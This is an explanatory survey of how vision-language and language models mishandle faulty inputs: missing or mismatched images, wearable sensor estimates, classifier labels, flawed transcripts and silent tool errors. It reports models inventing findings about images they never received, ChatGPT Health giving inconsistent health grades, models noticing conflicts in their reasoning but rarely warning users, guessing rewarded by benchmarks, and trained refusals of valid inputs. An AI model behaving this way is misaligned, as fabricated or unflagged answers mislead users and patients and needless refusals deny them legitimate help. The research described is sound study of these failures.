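In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of Vision-R1, a model trained to reason step by step about images. Perception errors made up 55.23% and logical errors 33.05%. The rest involved false background knowledge. Later models have similar trouble. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, covers 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributes 66% of the failures on still images to perception. The most common mistakes there were about which way something faced and what it was.

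Tian and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning helps by interrupting three models at various points and asking for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

In many failed cases, Vision-R1 could have given the right answer if it had stopped sooner. Tian and colleagues report that 32.35% of perception errors were recoverable in this way, but they also call these errors a majority, so the figure may be a share of all errors. Either way, it is a generous estimate, because it counts an error as recoverable if any one of several early stops produced the right answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

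One proposed explanation is that the model uses the image less and less as it writes. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier piece of input influences the next piece of output. In one plotted example from Vision-R1, the share of attention on the image fell to almost nothing.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, as *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out. The attention weights always add up to 1, and the image has a fixed number of pieces while the text keeps growing. If an image has 1,000 pieces, the question has 50 and all get equal weight, the image starts with 95% of the attention. After 3,950 pieces of reasoning, it has 20%. A model can avoid this only by giving image pieces more weight relative to text pieces as the text grows.

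A model's attention to an image may fall during reasoning because the model has already extracted the information it needs, so the fall doesn't prove that any information was lost. Tian and colleagues provided better evidence by inserting the image again at four points during the reasoning. Attention to it jumped each time, and final accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. So the fading does some harm, but the small gain suggests that many perception errors have another cause, such as misreading the image at the start. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports the same fading, and that training a model to keep using the image reduces it.

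### Answers about images that don't exist

Whisper writes text for silent recordings, and vision-language models similarly answer questions about images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any image. The questions covered 20 categories, from medical scans to birds and number plates. A response counted as a "mirage" if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any doubt.

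The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

Mirages became more common when Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Consumer apps produced them less often than the developer interfaces used in the main test, which suggests that the apps have some protection. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to a message raised the apps' rates to similar levels. A program that records an attachment and then loses the file could create the same situation by accident.

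Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times, each time stating that there was one attachment. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single results, but diseases were more common in total, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

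A failed upload could therefore cause a false alarm or false reassurance. In another test, GPT-5 wrote a formal report on a chest X-ray it had never received, concluding "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality".

The same ability inflates test scores. Across six benchmarks of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing, which would get about half the questions right on the yes-or-no radiology benchmark, so images may contribute more than the missing 20% to 30%. A small text-only model, trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, outperformed all the leading vision-language models and the average radiologist on a held-out test. Luck can't explain that result, so the questions themselves must have contained many clues to the answers.

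Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On the broadest, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better in 23 subjects when nobody mentioned the missing image and in only five when told to guess. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it has been told to guess. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the request to guess also asked for reasons and may simply have made the model more cautious.

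Test designers often ask a model to guess without the image to identify questions that don't need one, but this finding means that check will miss some. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image or a warning, which left only about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On the microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random among five options. The remaining questions are probably ones whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the lower score is no fairer a measure of the model's vision than the higher one.

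Mirages may also occur when an image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) compared answers given with and without the image, and labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the two were nearly the same. Using the internal activity of two models, they could often distinguish these answers from responses stating that the image was needed. They propose that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal picture. The labels are only a proxy, because a model that uses the image properly can still give the same answer as it would without it.

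### Training a model to decline

One way to reduce mirages is to check that the image fits the question before releasing the answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues did this in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), using a separate model that measures how well images match text. Without the check, 14 vision-language models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% on a set that included blank and unrelated images. The check reduced the rate to 7.5%.

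Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, changed the model itself. They argue that ordinary training does too little to make a model use the image. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct answers. Let V be the image, Q the question and A the answer. The lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring images exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with them by

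I(A;V|Q),

which is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If 95% of the training answers to "Is there a fracture?" are "yes", the question alone leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Even perfect vision can't improve the loss by more than that. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one.

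The TIDE method trains a model in two stages. In the first, the part of the model that connects images to language learns to match each question with its correct image and not with others. In the second, the model trains on each question with four images in turn: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. It learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given any of the others.

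Ahmed and colleagues applied this training to ten models in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random starting points. Before training, models given a blank or wrong image answered as if it supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. After training, they did so in 2.9% to 18.1%. The automatic judge overcounted mirages when compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower.

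The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, show which cases remain difficult:

| Input and response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind, mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind, mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image, needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row gives the rate of needless refusals, which varied from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but refused 44.3% of valid images. Its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

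The counterfactual images appear essential. When Ahmed and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%. Telling the original model to abstain when unsure cut the rate to 7.0%, but it then refused 38.0% of valid images. A separate check on the image matched the mirage rate of the model trained with counterfactual images and produced slightly fewer refusals, but it let fewer correct answers through.

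The value of this trade-off depends on how often images are blank or mismatched. If 1 upload in 100 is faulty in one of these ways, and the three kinds of fault are equally common, the average Qwen result implies about 36 fewer mirages and about 1,200 more needless refusals per 10,000 questions. That could still be acceptable for medical scans if a refusal sends the question to a person, but few people would tolerate it in an app that reads letters.

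An ordinary program can detect a missing or completely blank file with almost no computation and no change to the model, but it can't detect that a chest X-ray belongs to a different patient. The training also helped least when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one.

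## Sensors and classifiers: from an estimate to a verdict

A fitness watch calculates many of the numbers it records from signals that measure something else. Someone who doubts one of these numbers can't check it by looking again, as they could with an AI system's reading of a pressure gauge in a photograph. The downstream model receives a name, a number and a unit, which look the same whether a device measured the quantity or estimated it.

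One such number is VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. Low values are associated with heart disease and early death. Laboratories measure it by having a person exercise to exhaustion in a mask that analyses their breath.

### How a watch estimates VO2 max

A watch can't analyse breath, so Apple's watch estimates VO2 max from how the heart responds to exercise (Apple, 2021). An optical sensor picks up the pulse at the wrist, and software turns it into a heart rate. GPS and motion sensors supply speed and slope, and the wearer enters details such as age, sex, weight and any medication that limits heart rate. After more than one walk, run or hike on fairly flat ground, an algorithm combines these data into a single VO2 max estimate.

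Apple doesn't publish the algorithm, but a traditional way to estimate VO2 max is to extend a straight line from easier exercise up to the maximum heart rate. Suppose a 40-year-old's heart beats 120 times a minute during a slow jog that needs 25 units of oxygen, and 140 times during a faster one that needs 32. Each extra beat per minute corresponds to 0.35 more units. A common rule puts maximum heart rate at 220 minus age, or 180 here, so the estimated VO2 max is 32 + 40 × 0.35 = 46.

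On a hot day, the same person's heart might beat ten times a minute faster at both speeds. The line then gives 32 + 30 × 0.35 = 42.5, which is 3.5 lower, although the person is just as fit. The estimate would be too high by the same amount if their true maximum heart rate were 170 instead of 180.

Apple says heat, caffeine, dehydration, soft sand and a heavy rucksack can make its estimate too low. Beta blockers and similar drugs, which limit heart rate, can make it too high. In Apple's validation group, the average error for people taking these drugs was 11.8 units when the settings didn't include the medication and 1.6 when they did.

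### How far off the estimate is

*Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the watch with a laboratory treadmill test in 35 healthy adults. The watch's estimates were 6.25 units too low on average. The limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95% of individual errors, ran from 18.2 too low to 5.7 too high. For someone similar to these volunteers, a reading of 40 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 34 to 58.

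Adding six units to every reading would remove the average error in this group, but individual errors of up to about 12 in either direction would remain. The researchers also checked which fitness band the watch put each person in, based on percentiles for the general population. It put five of the 35 in the right band, 12 in a neighbouring one and 18 at least two bands away.

Two earlier studies had similar results. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025) tested several models of the watch on a treadmill. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* (Caserman, Yum and colleagues, 2024) used an exercise bike, which usually gives lower laboratory values than a treadmill.

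| Study | People | Average error (units) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Series 4 | 221 | +1.4 | not given |
| Caserman and colleagues, Series 7 | 19 | −4.5 | 15.8% |
| Lambe and colleagues (2025), several models | 28 | −6.1 | 13.3% |
| Lambe and colleagues (2026), Series 10 | 35 | −6.3 | 13.2% |

Apple's figure has the opposite sign, perhaps because its volunteers were older and less fit. Caserman and colleagues found that the watch tends to overestimate the fitness of unfit people and underestimate that of very fit people, and the other studies recruited mostly fit people.

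Apple's reference values were themselves straight-line projections to a predicted maximum heart rate, not directly measured maximums. If someone's true maximum heart rate is unusual, the projection and the watch's estimate may both be wrong in the same direction, and the comparison will miss part of the error.

The watch may track changes in one person better than it estimates that person's actual level. Apple reports good agreement between estimates made at least 28 days apart, but Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of this.

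### A grade for ten years of data

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that connects ChatGPT to a user's medical records and health apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested it that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

Fowler connected ten years of records to ChatGPT, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for recommendations and warning signs. It pointed out a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate but praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F.

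When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT apologised and called it "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". It offered a more useful score if he added his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. ChatGPT now had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it still based much of its negative assessment on the watch's VO2 max estimate and emphasised heart-rate variability, which the watch also measured.

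Fowler's resting heart rate chart showed large swings whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT treated them as changes in his health. Apple told Fowler that it keeps improving these measurements, which would fit the swings. Differences between devices are a general problem. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) notes that consumer devices vary in hardware and signal processing, with little standardisation.

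Fowler asked for a grade again and got a C. Further attempts produced grades from F to B. Between conversations, ChatGPT did not retain his age, his sex and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left his blood tests out of the analysis.

He also tried Anthropic's Claude, which had gained a similar connection to health data a few days after ChatGPT. Claude gave him a C, with a D+ for VO2 max, and its grade varied between C and B− when he asked again.

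Fowler's doctor rejected the F. He considered the risk of a heart attack so low that Fowler's insurance probably wouldn't pay for another fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless" and the variation in grades "totally unacceptable". He warned that such a tool could also reassure people who are ill. Fowler's doctor ordered a blood test to look more closely at his heart. It included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested testing.

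Both companies replied that their products were still in early testing and can't replace doctors or make diagnoses. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the wide swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs naturally vary and that Claude can give only general context for health data.

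### Sensor, caveat and language model

The watch's error can't explain why the grade kept changing. The recorded VO2 max estimates would have been the same each time Fowler repeated the question, so the range from F to B must have come from the language model or from the software that selected data for it. The system's failure to retain his age and sex could account for some of the variation, because the same VO2 max can be poor for a man of 30 and good for a woman of 70.

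It is harder to tell how much the watch contributed to the low grades. The average error in the 2026 study was enough to move someone two or three fitness bands, but Fowler reports no laboratory test of his VO2 max, so the watch's estimate may have been far too low or nearly right. The doctors' objection holds either way, because they had better evidence about his heart than a fitness estimate.

A separate fault is that ChatGPT described the limits of device data only after Fowler challenged the F. An earlier warning would not have made the estimate more accurate, so ChatGPT should also have accounted for the uncertainty when calculating the grade. A system that took the error range into account would have given VO2 max less weight than his blood pressure and cholesterol. It could also have recognized that a jump in heart rate on the day he switched to a new watch was probably due to the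 change of device.

Some of the trouble came from the question itself, because there is no standard way to turn ten years of health data into a letter grade. The chatbots improvised a scale for each answer. They could have declined, as they did when Fowler asked at what age he might die.

One person's test of an early product can't show how often such failures happen. A developer could study them by changing one thing at a time: repeating a question with identical data, replacing the watch's estimate with a laboratory value, or adding the error range to the input.

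MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, a US health official. A clinical trial had rejected Gleason's daughter because of a bowel disease. ChatGPT Health used the daughter's medical records to suggest that she had a different form of the disease that would not exclude her. The article doesn't report whether the trial's doctors agreed. Here the model compared documents written by clinicians, which is quite different from judging a decade of sensor estimates.

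### Later tests

OpenAI opened the service to adults across the US in July 2026, and an Android version followed in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) states that physicians tested the service extensively with connected health data before the July release. It warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, for example when a list still includes a medication the user has stopped taking. It gives no similar warning that a watch's estimate may be wrong.

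Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. NDTV reports that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the simulated emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the exam-like format contributed to such failures, but it tested only other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region. Neither study examined how ChatGPT Health handles sensor errors.

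Two studies from September 2026 used real data from wearable devices. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 people, with up to 500 days of measurements each, including VO2 max and resting heart rate. Fourteen language models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, where guessing would give 10%. They were generally weak at tasks that required calculation from the raw measurements, such as finding a trend or an unusual period.

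In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on Fitbit sleep and activity records. Their own model, with only 0.8 billion parameters, did better on every measure, but it had trained on 1,200 examples of the kind of guidance the test required, which probably gave it a considerable advantage.

Both studies treat the device's records as correct. In *WearableQA*, a program calculates the right answer from the recorded values, so a model that discounted a jump in those values because the user had changed watches could lose marks. These tests can therefore detect when a model misreads the records, but not when it trusts them too much.

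### When most alarms are false

A classifier assigns its input to a category and may pass on only a label, such as "irregular heart rhythm", which carries less information than an estimate. How likely the label is to be correct depends partly on how common the condition is.

Suppose a watch has a detector for a heart condition that 2% of its users have. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone, is 90%. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

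| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Doesn't have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 1,170 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, if p is the share of people with the condition, the probability that an alarm is right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Here, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098), or 0.16. False alarms outnumber true ones because the 10% false alarm rate applies to a group 49 times as large as the one the detector is meant to find.

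A language model that receives only the label might write, "You have an irregular heart rhythm, which can increase your risk of stroke." That states the condition as a fact, although only about one in six people who get this alarm have it, compared with one in 50 users overall. The alarm is a good reason to get a proper test, since it makes the condition eight times as likely, but the user probably doesn't have it.

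The language model can't work this out from the label alone. It also needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of similar users who have the condition. That share can vary widely. In a heart clinic where 20% of patients had the condition, 70% of the same detector's alarms would be right. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, 90% would be right. A developer who gave the watch's users that 90% as the detector's reliability would badly mislead them.

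A second alarm would raise the probability from 16% to 65%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the same loose strap caused both alarms, the second adds little evidence. Asking a chatbot to interpret the same alarm again adds no evidence about the heart.

### A language model that checks the classifier

One way to avoid repeating a wrong label is to have the language model compare it with the sensor readings. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested this on a public oil-well dataset. They had previously built classifiers that use pressure and temperature sensors to recognise problems such as a safety valve closing by mistake or a pipe blocked by ice-like solids called hydrates.

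An ordinary program first summarised how the readings from each of four sensors had changed, for example by how much, how fast and in which direction. The language model, Qwen3.5, received this summary instead of the raw signals. It compared the summary with written profiles of the known problems, then judged whether a proposed label was valid and explained why.

Lopes and colleagues gave it 187 proposals, of which 149 were correct:

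| Proposed label | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 49 |
| Wrong | 10 | 28 |

The model rejected 73.7% of the wrong labels, but also 32.9% of the correct ones. Of its 77 rejections, 49 were mistakes. If the system had discarded every rejected label, the checker's corruption rate would have been about one third. Lopes and colleagues instead intend for an engineer to read the explanation when the model disagrees with the classifier.

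The engineer's workload would depend on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time and the checker's two rejection rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 labels, the checker would reject about 37 of the 50 wrong ones and 312 of the 950 correct ones. The engineer would have to review 349 cases to find 37 errors. Among the labels that the checker accepted, 98% would be right, up from 95% before checking.

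Acceptance was more informative than rejection in the experiment too, since 91% of accepted labels were correct, compared with 80% of all proposed labels. Performance varied by problem. For mistaken valve closures, the model accepted 95% of correct labels and rejected 80% of wrong ones. For hydrates in the service line, it rejected 75% of wrong labels but also 71% of correct ones, so its rejections barely distinguished wrong labels from correct ones. A checker that rejects most labels, right or wrong, gives an engineer little help in deciding which to doubt, although Lopes and colleagues see this scepticism as the right kind of failure for a checker. These figures come from small groups, and the researchers ran each case only once.

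Lopes and colleagues picked each wrong label in the test at random from the other problems instead of using real classifier errors. They consider the resulting rejection rate conservative, but it seems more likely to be an overestimate, because a real classifier tends to confuse problems with similar readings, and those mistakes should be harder to catch than random ones.

The check also depends on accurate sensor readings. In this collection, the gauges deep in the well often stop reporting as a problem begins. Data preparation fills the gaps with neighbouring values or zeros, so the language model may be checking a label against a pressure that no gauge measured.

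## What the language model does with a faulty input

A language model that receives a faulty transcript, label or reading can repeat the error, correct it or make it worse, but it rarely tells the user that something looks wrong.

### Why warnings are rare

In the muffled voicemail, the recogniser gave "I can't come at three" a probability of only 0.40, but a plain-text interface passes on neither that number nor the two other wordings.

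The prompt then presents the sentence as material to work from. An instruction such as "Answer the user's question from this voicemail" is written as if the transcript were accurate, and the model usually has nothing to check the transcript against.

The model then writes a likely continuation, normally one that fits the preceding text. Garbled words don't reliably prevent this. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and found that models respond to these much as they do to rare concepts, about which they are especially prone to invent facts. A model may therefore respond to a misspelt drug name as it would to the name of an obscure drug. It may also write an answer when the input is missing altogether. GPT-5, for example, wrote a report on an X-ray it had never received.

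Training can also favour answering over admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore also train them to guess.

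Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. In the voicemail example, "yes" had a probability of 0.60. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point and answering "yes" earns 0.2 on average. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points and the same answer loses 0.6, so "I don't know" is better.

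Kalai and colleagues note that their argument, which also appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), covers models with search tools too. It is only a partial explanation for a cascade, because it concerns doubt that the model already has. A wrong transcript that reads well may raise no doubt, and better grading wouldn't change that. Tests of tool use create a related incentive. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that these tests largely assume the tools return correct results. A model can therefore gain little on such a test by questioning them.

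*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account and blames the architecture. On this view, a model can't detect that its words lack support, so "I don't know" is another phrase it has learned to produce in certain contexts. Two results count against the strong form of this claim. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training, which significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Yang and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from the internal activity of three models whether a code tool had just returned a correct or a corrupted number. However, those models could do most of the arithmetic themselves, so there may be no such signal for a misheard surname.

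*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the narrower objection that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Exam-style grading is also unlikely to be the only incentive. People who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and models trained on their ratings can acquire the same bias.

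### Correcting a transcript without the audio

Some developers have a language model clean up the transcript before any other stage uses it. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, tested this step with and without access to the recording. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can process audio. It corrected its own first drafts and the output of a separate recogniser (Whisper for English, GigaAM for Russian).

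The analysis covered 2,260 clips of synthetic Russian speech, 270 clips from Russian audiobooks and 284 clips of English medical dictation. The table shows the break rate, the corruption rate for whole transcripts.

| Recordings | Own drafts, without → with audio | Recogniser's transcripts, without → with audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 31.9% → 2.6% | 18.1% → 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% → 1.0% | 4.0% → 3.0% |
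| English medical dictation | 12.8% → 2.3% | 13.8% → 6.9% |

Gemini introduced errors into 13–32% of its own correct drafts when it revised them without the audio, and into 1–3% when it had the audio. In one case, it changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" without the audio, but left it unchanged with the audio.

Word error rate can hide this damage. On the medical recordings, correction without audio lowered the word error rate of Gemini's drafts by 0.88 points, even though it introduced errors into about one in eight correct drafts. On the synthetic speech, 79% of the drafts were already perfect, so correction without audio had few errors to fix, and it raised the word error rate from 2.39% to 5.17%.

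In the most worrying example, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and Whisper transcribed it as "oxyconosol". Without the audio, Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", the brand name of an opioid painkiller. With the audio, it wrote the right name. A pharmacist who saw "oxyconosol" would probably stop and check, because no such drug exists, but wouldn't have that reason to question "oxycontin". The correction made the error harder to notice, yet the word error rate stayed the same because one wrong word had replaced another.

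The same habit can also help. Gemini's own draft of another dictation contained "forxa". Without the audio, the model changed it to "forxiga", the diabetes drug the speaker had named. With the audio, it left the mistake in place. In both dictations, the model working from text alone replaced a non-word with a familiar drug name, and readers can't tell from the resulting text which replacement was right.

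When Gemini had access to the audio, it repaired fewer words in its own drafts but more in the recogniser's transcripts. On medical dictation, the share of words it repaired in Whisper's output rose from 2.06% without the audio to 3.31% with it. Kudryavtsev and colleagues hypothesise that the audio added little information when Gemini had already used it to make the draft, but provided new evidence when another system had made the transcript.

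The instructions also differed between the two conditions. Without audio, Gemini was told to leave doubtful or plausible wording unchanged. With audio, the instructions were less strict, and for the recogniser's transcripts Gemini was told to trust the recording over the text. The reduction in damage with audio is therefore hard to attribute to more cautious instructions, but the difference in instructions may explain some of the extra repairs. The break rates for the audiobooks and medical dictation are based on few correct transcripts and count harmless spelling changes as errors, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

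A second model, Voxtral-Small-24B, behaved differently. Without the audio, it rarely changed anything, so it improved only 1.5–3.8% of its own faulty drafts, compared with 24.2–27.8% for Gemini. Adding the audio increased its repairs in all six comparisons. Damage fell on medical dictation but rose in three of the other four. A third model, GPT Audio, received both the recogniser's transcript and the recording, but still broke 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts on two of the three sets of recordings. Access to the audio seems to restrain a model that would otherwise edit too much, but not always.

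A more cautious procedure can make correction from text alone worthwhile. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o check a transcript for errors, and left it unchanged if it found none. Otherwise the model located the doubtful word, considered its pronunciation, listed similar-sounding candidates and chose one. The system kept the original unless the correction passed a final check. This reduced the share of wrong characters on a Mandarin test from 5.17% to 4.06%, and the word error rate on clean English recordings from 3.77% to 3.43%. The number of inserted words rose in both cases, so the model still added words the speaker hadn't said.

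### When a tool returns a wrong result

Language models can also call upstream components themselves. A tool is a program that a model can use while it works, such as a search engine, a calculator or another language model. An agent is a system in which a model uses tools over several steps. A silent tool error is a wrong result that is well formed and comes with no error message. A misheard word in a tidy transcript has the same features, so experiments on silent tool errors are relevant to cascades.

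In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models simple arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's output. The models often copied the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and most did much worse than they had without a calculator. The researchers also asked two models that could process images to check an object detector's labels against the picture, and neither scored above 69 out of 100.

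Yang and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with 14 newer models. They let each model call a tool, then altered the part of the result that mattered. The adoption rate is how often the false content ended up in the final answer. The override rate is the same measure, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool, with a plausible error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
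|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program running code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, models still repeated it in 12.6% of their answers. Stronger models did better, but on a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted about half of the plausible errors, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

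Whether a language model adopts a wrong number can depend heavily on where the number came from. In one comparison, six models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results when these came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool. The source made much less difference for search results and summaries, so the models don't simply accept information more readily from tools than from people. They may have learned that code is usually more accurate at arithmetic than users are.

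A language model that passes on a faulty input has often detected the problem. Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in arithmetic runs where the model gave the tool's wrong number as its final answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet across all the models' search and arithmetic runs that ended in a false answer, only 4.2% of the answers warned the user. One model, Muse Glimmer, accounted for most of the warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%. The reasoning available for the two GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often than Qwen's, but OpenAI provides only summaries, which may leave such remarks out.

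### What raises detection

Language models are most likely to notice a faulty input when it comes with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models multi-step tasks and introduced one fault into each run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates their ability to detect silent errors. Versions of the models with extra reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions.

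*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models noticed errors less often in online shopping tasks. Ten recent models noticed 21–34% of silent errors, and their success rates fell from 72–83% with correct values to 28–40% with faulty ones. The benchmark counted an error as noticed only if the model identified it and took some action. This standard is stricter than Kraishan's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

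How often models noticed an error also depended on its type. They noticed only 10–12% of errors that assigned the wrong category, compared with 34% of errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range. In one of the shopping examples, a tool labels a user's main interest as "blockchain" because of a passing mention in a video, although the user mostly watches local football. The label looks wrong only if the model considers the user's history. Labels from an upstream classifier are likely to cause the same difficulty.

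Instructions to be careful have mixed results. In the broken-calculator test, one sentence warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. Kraishan told two models to check every tool result, and detection of silent errors hardly moved, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models:

| Added instruction | Search: accuracy with correct results | Search: errors adopted | Code: errors adopted |
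|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing search results with existing knowledge made the models reject more false results, but also some true ones. Verification avoided this problem. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested an automatic check that repeated each search and discarded results that didn't match. The check helped a Qwen model but made a Llama model worse.

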